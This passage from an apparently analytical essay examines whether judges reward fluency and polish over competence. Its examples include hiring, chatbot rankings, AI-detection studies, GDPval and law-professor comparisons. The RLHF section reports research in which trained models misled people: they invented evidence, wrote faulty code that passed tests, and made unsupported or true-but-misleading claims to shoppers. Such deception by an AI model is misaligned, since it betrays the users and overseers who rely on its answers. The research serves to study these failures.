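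Later results conflict on whether fluent lecturers also improve learning. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, again found that fluency raised confidence without improving learning. In the three experiments in Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues' *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (2020), the fluent lecturer generally made people more confident, but people also remembered more. It is therefore fairly safe to say that fluency raises confidence, but much less clear that the extra confidence is always unearned.

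The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* predicts that doctors, too, will feel they are learning more from training material that is easy to use. Some psychologists have suggested making material slightly awkward so that people think harder, but researchers in other studies dispute that this works.

Similarly, a reviewer who easily follows a clear explanation of a statistical method may feel that she has checked the method, when she has only understood the description.

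### When difficult prose impresses experts

The surface features that impress a judge depend on what good work usually looks like in the field. When Armstrong tested management professors, they preferred writing that was harder to read.

He took the conclusions of four published papers and rewrote them without changing the content. To make them easier to read, he cut unnecessary words, replaced difficult words with simple ones and split long sentences. For two of the papers he also wrote a version harder to read than the original. Then 32 professors at three American business schools each read one version of every passage, without author or journal names, and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. More than 87% of them had refereed articles for journals.

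The easy versions were rated about 3.3 on average and the originals 4.1. Armstrong saw this as modest support for the idea that unintelligible writing raises an author's standing. But when he made two of the passages even harder, both were rated slightly below the originals. The professors may have rewarded prose for sounding like a journal article rather than for being hard to follow. The sample was also only four passages, and one of them accounted for much of the gap, with 2.9 for the easy version and 4.6 for the original.

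The professors saw only the conclusions, so they could not check the research. They could have declined to rate its competence, but they gave ratings and reported an average confidence of 4.3 out of 7.

An AI system trained on millions of journal articles can write in the style a field's referees expect. In this respect, it may pass a blind test more easily with expert judges than with the public, because experts have stronger expectations about how competent work sounds.

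### Cover letters before and after AI

Researchers can see directly how hiring changes when good writing becomes easy to produce, because they can compare the same market before and after. On Freelancer.com, employers post one-off jobs, such as building a website, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes the economist Anaïs Galdin as saying that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. They cannot investigate all of them, so they look for quick signs of who is good.

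A proposal written for the specific job used to be one of those signs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely proposals for coding jobs fitted the job description, and used click data to estimate how long each had taken to write. Before AI writing tools became common, a worker whose proposal was one standard deviation more tailored had the same advantage as one who bid $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because they took more effort to write and workers who put in that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

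After AI tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted success among the people they hired. Galdin and Silbert could also see which proposals workers had written with the AI tool that the platform introduced in April 2023. Among those, the more tailored proposals had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before AI to estimate how useful written proposals had been as a signal of ability. In their model, effort comes more easily to able workers, so they write better proposals on average, and employers infer ability from the writing. The estimated correlation between the proposal and ability was 0.55, while everything else employers could see, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. They then simulated the same market without written proposals. Employers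 hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and without proposals they had little way to show that they were worth the higher price.

These two figures come from a simulation, not from hiring records after AI arrived. The model estimates each worker's ability from his bid and effort. The simulation assumes that proposals become completely useless and that nothing else changes, including how much AI helps people do the job itself. The figures are a good estimate of how much employers had relied on writing, but the actual loss could be smaller. Even in the simulation, employers were slightly better off, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

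In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the cover-letter tool on the same platform. They found that workers with access to it tailored their letters more closely and heard back from employers more often. Weaker writers' letters improved the most.

In two field experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved cover letters, again mostly for weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in the standard parts of the letter, which had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Judges in a blind test of AI work lack this information, so they cannot adjust in the same way.

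On Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that under some conditions AI makes writing reveal skill more clearly. If able people gain much more from the tools than others do, the gap between their letters and everyone else's will widen. On Freelancer.com the weaker writers gained most, so the gap narrowed.

### Length, layout and tone in AI answers

The largest collection of human preferences between AI answers comes from public chatbot rankings. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The visitor may be an expert on the question or know nothing about it.

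In 2024 the people who ran the ranking examined how much style affected these votes, and found that longer answers and those with more headings, lists and bold text tended to win. Length mattered by far the most. They then introduced *style control*, which estimates what the ranking would be if the answers were alike in these respects. It adds one term to the standard formula for turning votes into a ranking:

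log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + *w* × (difference in style)

The log-odds are the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The weight *w* is estimated from all the votes. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths can explain, *w* is positive for length, and the formula attributes that part of the success to length instead of to the model. Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons against a rival, a log-odds of about 0.41. If its longer answers account for 0.25 of that, it would win about 54% when both chatbots' answers were equally long. When the operators applied the correction, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and some that wrote more plainly rose.

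The correction adjusts only for features that have been measured, so a confident or flattering tone can still affect the ranking. It can also remove too much. If a model's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning that its rival left out, the formula may attribute part of that advantage to length alone. And because it corrects averages, it cannot show whether the voter was right about any particular answer.

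In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and asked paid raters to look for errors. The raters underestimated the number of factual errors in assertive answers. Those models are long obsolete, but raters may still make the same mistake. Assertive answers lack the hesitant wording that hints to readers where to check.

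Most of this evidence concerns members of the public or paid raters. Subject experts can do better, especially when warned about fluency. In *LitReview Arena*, the AI judge Qwen3 rated the human drafts poorly, but the experts, whom Zhao and colleagues had warned about fluency, did not. Because every expert received the warning, the study cannot separate its effect from that of expertise.

### What training on approval rewards

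Judges' preferences can affect the AI system itself as well as its score, because developers use people's verdicts to train it. This training method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

In a typical version, the model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they like best. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the first model so that answers with a high predicted score become more likely, and repeat this over many requests.

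This procedure measures whether an answer is correct only through the people who judged it. When they can recognise mistakes, correct answers earn more approval and the model becomes more accurate. Otherwise, a wrong answer can earn just as much approval if it has other qualities the judges like.

In an invented example, a model is right half the time, and judges approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 60% overall. Raising the model's accuracy to 60% would raise overall approval to 64%. If confident wording instead raised approval of wrong answers to 60% and left approval of correct ones unchanged, overall approval would rise to 70% with no gain in accuracy. Confident wording is also much easier to learn than the subject, so training would favour it, and the share of approved answers that were wrong would rise from 33% to 43%.

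In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered questions about a long text or written a correct program. RLHF made the model no better at either task, but people became more likely to accept its wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained model sometimes invented evidence for its wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people tried on them. The researchers had not set out to train a misleading model. The judges would have caught more of the errors with more time, but judges in many blind tests are also short of time.

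In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied judges who could not check what an AI assistant told them. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The assistant helped a shopper choose among three products. The shopper could see only the prices, while the assistant also had some or all of the products' specifications. Liang and colleagues set up 3,600 scenarios. In a third, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had a feature the shopper wanted, in a third it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in a third it did not cover the feature. The table shows how often the model Llama-3-8b told the shopper that the product had the feature, before and after training on shoppers' immediate satisfaction.

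| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, about 73% of the assistant's positive claims were supported by the information it had, compared with only 39% after training. If a shopper had ignored the assistant and assumed that the product had the feature, that assumption would have been supported in 33% of cases, so the trained assistant's claims were only slightly more reliable. Yet more than 80% of its responses now received the highest satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase.

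They also checked whether the training had confused the model about the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave each option as an estimate of what it believed. Those estimates had not deteriorated nearly as much as its statements to shoppers. To measure the gap, they defined a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

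The index is 0 when claims always match beliefs or always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs. Training raised it by about 0.29.

Besides making false claims, the assistant also made more statements that were true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, these statements harmed shoppers' choices more than any other kind of misleading language that Liang and colleagues measured. They are also hard to catch in a blind test, because a judge who checks each sentence will find that it is true.

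The shopping experiment used small, now old models and rewarded them for the shopper's satisfaction before he could find out what he had bought. On the researchers' broader set of 2,400 scenarios, misleading language became only about 8 to 10% more common, depending on the type. Human readers also agreed very little about which passages were misleading or empty, with scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Commercial developers also use many other kinds of training. For mathematics and programming, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check, so polish alone is not rewarded. Most strategy memos and replies to a distressed person have no such check, and approval remains one of the few things a developer can measure.

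Training after the initial phase also gives AI writing a recognisable style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue passages from essays, news articles, fiction and scientific abstracts, keeping the continuations to similar lengths. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 9.2% of the text from models before this later training and 98.5% of the text from models after it. Pangram does not measure quality, and human ratings are only part of the later training. But Anand and colleagues describe the style as polished and highly regular. If nearly every answer reads this way, the style does not help readers decide which answers to trust.

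### When presentation is part of quality

Judges are often right to prefer clear, well-organised work. A leaflet that tells patients how to take a medicine fails if they misunderstand it, even when every sentence is true. Programmers have to maintain code that others wrote, so code is better when it is readable. Many GDPval tasks called for slides, spreadsheets or formatted documents, and a client who asked for a presentation can reasonably object to a badly laid-out one. The students in the Ware and Williams experiment who preferred lively lectures also did better on the test after them.

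A judge can favour polish for two reasons. She may value it for itself, as the reader of a patient leaflet should, or she may take it as a sign of something she hasn't checked, such as whether the dose is right. We can't tell which from her verdict alone. Suppose she then learns that the polished leaflet gives the wrong dose and the plain one gives the right dose. If she still prefers the polished leaflet, she has the wrong priorities. More likely she would change her mind at once, which would mean that her first verdict was based on a guess about the dose.

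How much polish should count also depends on how easily poor presentation can be fixed. A client can see immediately that an accurate report is ugly, and an AI system can now fix the layout in a few minutes. But if a well-presented report contains a wrong figure, the client may not find out until he has acted on it.

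## Whether experts can tell that a machine did the work

In most tests of whether they can identify AI writing, specialists do little better than guessing, despite having read thousands of pages by their colleagues. Detection software can recognise most AI writing by its style.

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen of them, with 2,285 participants, concluded that people could not do this reliably. In the studies of personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts, which readers normally use to judge the author's ability, average accuracy was 58%.

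The review understates what some judges can do, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges and ignored how many pieces each one read. In one study, two people who assessed applicants for a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements 97% and 99% of the time. A score of 99% is only possible over dozens of statements, so this wasn't luck. But because there were only two judges, the review does not count the result as better than chance.

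### Psychologists, admissions readers and coaches

Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, showed 43 Swedish clinicians, nearly all of them psychologists, letters from readers of a newspaper advice column. Each letter came with two replies, one written for the newspaper by an expert and one by a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had told the chatbot to write like a psychologist with a newspaper column and removed obvious signs of AI such as bullet points. The clinicians judged 208 replies and identified the author correctly 45% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance.

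The clinicians' guesses were closely related to how much they liked the reply. For emotional empathy, they gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 to replies they thought an expert had written, and 2.42 to those they thought came from AI. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts. But nobody had told the clinicians who wrote each reply, so they could easily have guessed that a person wrote a reply because they found it warm.

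If so, the identification test partly measured which replies the judges preferred. A judge who always attributes the reply she prefers to the human will be right only when she prefers the human's reply. If she prefers the machine's reply in 55% of pairs, she will identify the author correctly in 45%, however clearly she sees the difference.

Readers of medical school applications made the same association. In *Death of the Personal Statement* (2025), 17 of them judged essays that applicants wrote in 2019, before AI chatbots, and essays that ChatGPT wrote from summaries of the applicants' essays. They identified the author correctly 56% of the time, and were more likely to attribute an essay to a person if they had given it a high score. If the 325 verdicts were independent, 56% is slightly better than chance. Counting only the 17 readers, as Ramos does, gives a margin of error from about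 34% to 76%.

Surgeons have done no better in two studies that Ramos includes. In one, eight spine surgeons and trainees could not tell ChatGPT's personal statements from those of applicants for surgical training. In the other, 20 oral surgeons judged whether AI had written full-length research manuscripts and were right 54% of the time.

Wachholz, Manno and colleagues (2025) ran the smallest of these studies, *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes*. They showed six coaches from elite sport two twelve-week plans for a beginner's first half marathon, one written by an experienced running coach and the other by ChatGPT. Four of the six correctly identified ChatGPT's plan. Wachholz and colleagues drew one of the boldest conclusions in this group of studies, that even professional coaches often cannot tell the difference and that AI plans might therefore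 match those of experienced coaches.

Six people guessing would get four or more right about a third of the time, so the result is almost no evidence about whether coaches can spot AI plans. In interviews, all six coaches thought ChatGPT's plan suited the beginner better, mainly because it was simpler, and one thought the human plan demanded too much running. Their reasons are better evidence of the plan's quality than the two wrong guesses, but six opinions about a single pair of plans are still weak evidence.

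### Exam scripts from students who did not exist

In all these studies, the judges knew that some of the work might come from a machine. An earlier experiment, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024), tested markers who had no such warning. In summer 2023, the researchers submitted 63 scripts by GPT-4 for take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, under the names of invented students. The markers flagged only four for any kind of misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two of those. The AI scripts' grades averaged about five percentage points higher than those of the real students.

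The share of AI scripts that went unflagged, 94%, is not comparable with the error rates in identification tests. Only about one in twenty of the scripts submitted were AI work, and flagging one meant raising a formal concern about a student, so a marker who thought a script was probably AI work might reasonably have said nothing. People are also better at identifying AI when they know they might encounter it. In a small study in Ramos's review, people who knew that their conversation partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not been told.

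University guidance told markers to look out for answers that seemed "too good to be true", and some markers gave this as a reason for suspicion. They also mentioned references that did not seem to exist. So a marker could suspect a script because it was unusually good or because it contained a serious fault.

### People who write with AI

Some people are very good at spotting AI text, but others are close to guessing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles, half of them written by AI. Four freelancers who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5.

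A fifth freelancer, who edited AI text every day, got almost everything right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience. On the same articles, these five frequent users caught 93% of the AI articles on average and mistook about 3% of the human ones for AI. They judged 300 articles in all, including some that a model had written to avoid detection, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They had received no training, and nobody told them which answers were right.

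They also explained each verdict. The table shows the clues they mentioned most often.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What suggested AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Predictable patterns, such as lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No small errors, few dashes or ellipses |
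| Originality | 24% | Safe writing with no surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound alike, and like the article itself |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

The less experienced freelancers looked at some of the same things but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words AI overused. They also thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, when the opposite was true. Colby and Hilf's psychiatrists may have had the same difficulty with PARRY.

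None of the clues in the table requires knowledge of the article's subject. Someone who knows nothing about genetics can notice that every geneticist quoted in an article sounds like a press release, while a geneticist who has never used a chatbot may find no factual errors and assume that a person wrote it. Researchers usually choose judges for identification tests because they know the subject, which probably explains much of the judges' poor performance.

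Knowledge of AI can also be narrow. One of the frequent users relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. This person caught 80% of Claude's articles but also mistook 30% of the human ones for AI. Another took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. That worked until OpenAI's o1-pro, a newer model, used them too, and this person caught only 17% of its articles. The majority vote stayed accurate because the others relied on different clues. All these models are now old, and frequent users would need to learn the writing patterns of current ones.

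### Differences that judges do not see

Automated detectors show that AI and human writing often differ even when judges perform at chance. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen AI passage a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Pangram, the best of the four detectors they tested, did so at least 99.7% of the time for every model and type of text, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

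Detectors do worse when AI rewrites a person's text or imitates a person's style. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 26% to 45% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. The Decoder reports that three detectors missed fewer than 1% of ordinary AI passages in a test by the research group Epoch AI, but missed many more when AI models imitated a particular author.

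General-purpose models can now detect AI writing too. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, as many as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. It also found that when people wrote up an AI's story ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 still attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time.

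In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) used human judges to look for such differences in content. They collected game-theory problems from courses at five American universities and had GPT-5 write others. Another model rewrote all the problems in the same style so that the judges could not identify the author by style. The judges were 67 students who had taken game theory, 35 of them studying for a PhD in economics. Each judged 40 problems and earned 50 cents for every correct answer.

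The students were right 50.9% of the time, and the PhD students did no better than the undergraduates. Unlike the inexperienced freelancers, the students seem to have known how little they could tell, since on average they expected to get 54% right.

A simple formula did much better. It used nine features that a computer can count, such as words and equations, and was right on 67% to 70% of problems that had not been used to fit it. The most consistent clue was the ratio of solution length to problem length, which averaged 2.27 for the professors' problems and 1.66 or 1.96 for GPT-5's, depending on its instructions. One AI model had written all the solutions, so the professors' problems did seem to require more reasoning for each line of set-up.

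Golub and colleagues also report that the students' verdicts contain a weak signal when pooled. They put the probability of doing so well by luck at 1.4%, which seems too low. They estimated chance performance at 48.8% by shuffling the "human" and "GPT-5" labels, apparently because the shuffled pool contained more GPT-5 problems than human ones. But the students saw about as many of each, so chance was 50%. Someone guessing on 2,680 problems would match the students' 50.9% or beat it about one time in six. The students did slightly better, 53.4%, when they could see the solutions and felt at least moderately confident. Luck would produce a result that good in a given subgroup only about 2% of the time, but there were several subgroups. The formula is much stronger evidence that the two sets of problems differ.

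A professor who uses one question from GPT-5 will probably get one that looks normal. If she uses GPT-5 for all of a course's questions, her students may get less practice in working from a short description to a long argument, and no single question would reveal the change. The test used by Golub and colleagues can't show whether this would harm the students, because it measures "distinguishability rather than quality".

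### Why identification says little about competence

Judges may or may not identify a piece of AI work, and the work may or may not be competent. All four combinations occur.

| | Judges usually identified it | Judges did not reliably identify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | ChatGPT's half-marathon plan, which all six coaches thought suited the runner better | GPT-5's game-theory problems |
| **Not competent** | AI news articles that quoted invented people | RANDOM-PARRY's replies, which ignored what the interviewer typed |

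The evidence is weaker for the competent row. Wachholz and colleagues did not have a runner follow the plan, and Golub and colleagues did not set the problems for a class, though they checked ten solutions by hand and found them correct. The invented quotations are a clearer case, because a news article that quotes people who don't exist has failed, however well it reads. The models in Russell and colleagues' study had only a headline, subheading, length and publication name to work from. Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

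Judges can fail to recognize incompetent work as a machine's because its faults are hard to see, or because they know that people make the same mistakes. For example, a reader who finds a weak argument in a student's essay has no particular reason to suspect a machine. Judges can also recognize good work as a machine's because of a harmless mannerism, or because it is better than people usually manage, as Feigenbaum noticed.

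The same clues can lead judges to mistake human work for AI work. When the frequent users wrongly labelled human articles as AI-written, they often pointed to words such as "delve". Desai and colleagues report that in May 2026 critics accused a writer of using AI for a story that later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The writer was cleared, but the story would have been no worse if the accusation had been true.

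A developer can also make AI work harder to identify without making it better. Franke Föyen and colleagues removed bullet points from the chatbot's replies, which hid a sign of AI but did not improve the advice. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that three AI systems could pass for human in short conversations when suitably prompted. A prompt can change how a model comes across without adding to its knowledge of medicine or law.

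In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers could not reliably tell AI news text from human text, and they did no better with small models that anyone can download than with the much more capable GPT-4o. If escaping identification showed competence, the weaker models should have been easier to spot.

Recognizing AI work can still provide a little evidence about its quality when mistakes help judges recognize it. Suppose half of an AI system's legal memos are sound. Judges recognize 50% of the sound memos as AI work from their phrasing, and 60% of the unsound ones because a few also cite cases that don't exist. Of the memos they don't recognize, 56% are sound, compared with 50% of all the memos, but an employer would learn far more by looking up the cited cases.

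Identification tests are more useful for checking whether a blind test was really blind. But the clinicians' guesses were so closely tied to their ratings that it would be safer to have a separate group guess, including some people who often write with AI. Hiding the source from an AI judge is even harder, because the best models can recognise most AI text without being told what to look for.

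## Whether experts prefer AI work to professional work in blind comparisons

Experts may have a firm opinion about which of two reports is better even if they can't tell which one a machine wrote, so researchers often ask for that opinion when comparing AI systems with professionals. Two large tests in late 2025 gave results that seem hard to reconcile. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in nearly half of comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index, judges accepted the best AI agent's work on one in forty freelance projects.

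### Office tasks in 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval around 44 occupations in which people work mostly on computers, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. In one task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, an audio technician must draw a one-page plan of a band's stage. The plan must show every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker, with numbered lists of the sound system's inputs and outputs. A plan that looks tidy could still omit necessary equipment, such as the box that connects the bass player's accordion.

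Experts judged AI work on 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five from each occupation. A judge from the relevant occupation read the request and any source files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained the ranking. Judging the work on a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes for a professional to do the task. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

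Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons, which put it close to the professionals but still behind them. Patwardhan and colleagues write that models matched or beat the professionals in just over half of the tasks, but this seems to be a slip, because the professionals won just over half (52.4%). Counting ties as successes also makes a model look slightly better than it is. If two sets of work were equally good and experts called a tie 10% of the time, each side would win or tie 55% of comparisons.

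Some judges may have guessed which work came from AI. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but didn't change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. An expert who recognised AI work could have scored it higher or lower for that reason, and we can't tell from the scores how often that happened.

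### Layout and accuracy

Experts liked Claude Opus 4.1's work best, though it did not make the fewest mistakes. Claude stood out for the look of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 for its accuracy, which included following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the judges' explanations, they found that Claude lost most often because it had not followed the instructions. GPT-5 had the fewest failures of that kind and lost mainly because of formatting.

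The results by file format suggest that layout helped Claude. It had the highest win rate for PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and every other format except plain text. GPT-5 led on plain text, which leaves little room for layout, though win rates remained low. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. They also used different tools for Claude, running it through Anthropic's own app to use its improved file-creation feature, which may explain part of its lead on formatted files.

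An experiment with GPT-5 avoids these problems because it kept the model and the tasks the same. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long prompt telling it to check its work for correctness, inspect every page as an image, avoid unusual characters and cut excess words. GPT-5 then inspected its pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points.

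Formatting probably accounts for much of that gain, since most of the prompt is about appearance and only one of its five required steps compares the work with what the client asked for. But GPT-5 also chose the best of four attempts, so the prompt may not account for the whole gain. Five points is a modest gain given how bad the faults were, which suggests that the experts were not judging mainly by appearance.

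### Newer scores and AI judges

Later models score far higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's table does not name the judges. However, Epoch AI, a research group that republishes scores from GDPval's public leaderboard, describes the scoring as a blind comparison by a human expert in the field.

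If human experts did judge GPT-5.5, they preferred the professional's work in only 15% of comparisons. The earlier estimate, based on how often the judges agree, is that they are wrong about 18% of the time. They would therefore prefer the professional's work about that often even if the AI's work were always better, so a better model could hardly score much higher on GDPval.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, which includes models released up to November 2026. It compares the models' work with each other's and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 (1866), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) are effectively tied for first, with margins of error of about 25 points. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the judge in an earlier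 version was another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro. For the current version, Artificial Analysis says only that the ratings come from blind comparisons of pairs. It sets the scale by fixing one model's rating at 1600, so the ratings rank the models but don't show whether any of them matches a professional.

AI judges agree with experts fairly often. OpenAI's automated judge agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but the judge did worse on OpenAI's stronger models. In *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged GDPval tasks and agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), though with so few comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

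Zeinali and colleagues also collected work both from experts who worked alone and from experts who used AI. The model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones, and the assisted experts took about 23% less time. A claim that AI matches professionals may therefore hold only for professionals who don't use AI. However, part of the drop could come from the AI judge. If the judge rates AI's writing style higher, GLM 5.2 would have had an advantage over the unassisted experts that it didn't have over the assisted ones.

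### Sixteen law professors

Judges in GDPval could spend nearly two hours on a task. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked for much quicker judgments in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. They recruited 16 American professors who teach contract law from the same casebook to write the kind of questions students ask after class, then chose 40 of them. Some questions ask for a rule or a case summary, while others apply the law to new facts or ask about its purpose. In one, somebody promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, but when the swimmers are halfway there, he shouts through a bullhorn that he revokes the offer. The question is whether the winner can still claim the prize.

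Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, spending no more than about three minutes on each and avoiding research if possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, with instructions to write about 90 words. NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as likely to harm a student's learning.

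The AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors' answers, and all 16 judges chose the AI's answer more often than a colleague's. On average, judges flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of professors' answers as harmful. The professors' results varied widely. One won 3% of comparisons with the AI systems and another won 51%, and the share of a professor's answers that judges flagged ranged from 1% to 40%. The AI systems did about as well as the best of the 16 professors and far better than the average one.

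This comparison is realistic for questions after class, which professors have to answer on the spot, but it is weaker evidence of what they could write with an hour and a library. Leaving out the few answers for which professors had done research or did not teach the subject barely changed the result, so unfamiliarity with the topics does not explain it.

The judges also worked quickly. In trial runs, a comparison took about 45 seconds, roughly long enough to read two 90-word answers once. But these professors teach basic contract law and should recognise many errors without looking anything up. If Gemini's answers had often been fluent but wrong, it should have done worse on questions about cases and statutes, where the professors should notice errors most easily. It won 77% of comparisons on those questions and 74% on questions that applied the law to new facts.

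Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed more often than a calculated minimum. But under the formula used, agreement can never fall below that minimum, so the comparison can't test the claim. Two judges who each picked Gemini at random 76% of the time would agree in about 63% of comparisons. The professors agreed in about 65% of comparisons on legal doctrine and on new facts, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. Only the policy figure is clearly higher than chance. The wide gap between the best and worst professors is better evidence of a shared standard, since purely personal tastes would not leave one colleague with 3% and another with 51%. But that standard could partly be a preference for longer answers.

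### How much style explains

GDPval's judges saw slides and spreadsheets, so layout could affect their verdicts. Salinas and colleagues removed most of that influence by telling the AI systems not to use bullet points and standardising the formatting of all answers. They then tested whether other surface features could explain why the AI answers won.

The researchers measured seven features of every answer with counts and formulas that ignore its meaning. For example, they measured clarity with a readability score and teaching support partly by counting question marks. They then estimated a weight for each feature from the judges' choices, much as Chatbot Arena's style control does. The table gives these weights. The last column, calculated from them, shows how often an answer would beat an otherwise similar answer if it scored one standard deviation higher on that feature.

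| Feature | Weight | Win rate with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm) | 0.634 | 65% |
| Confident tone | 0.060 | 51% |
| Nuanced reasoning | 0.018 | 50% |
| Structure | −0.006 | 50% |
| Legal references | −0.058 | 49% |
| Clarity (readability score) | −0.262 | 43% |
| Teaching support | −0.371 | 41% |

Only length, clarity and teaching support had statistically significant effects. Longer answers won more often, while answers that were easier to read or gave more teaching support won less often. Length could have favoured the AI systems despite their word limit, because the researchers based that limit on answers the professors had written to their own questions, not on the answers the systems competed against.

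Salinas and colleagues used these weights to predict how often the AI answer should win each comparison. They sorted the comparisons into ten groups by predicted win rate and checked how often the AI answer actually won. If the seven features explained the whole advantage, a group with a predicted win rate of 60% should have produced about 60% AI wins. But the AI answers consistently won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest in the group with the lowest predicted win rate.

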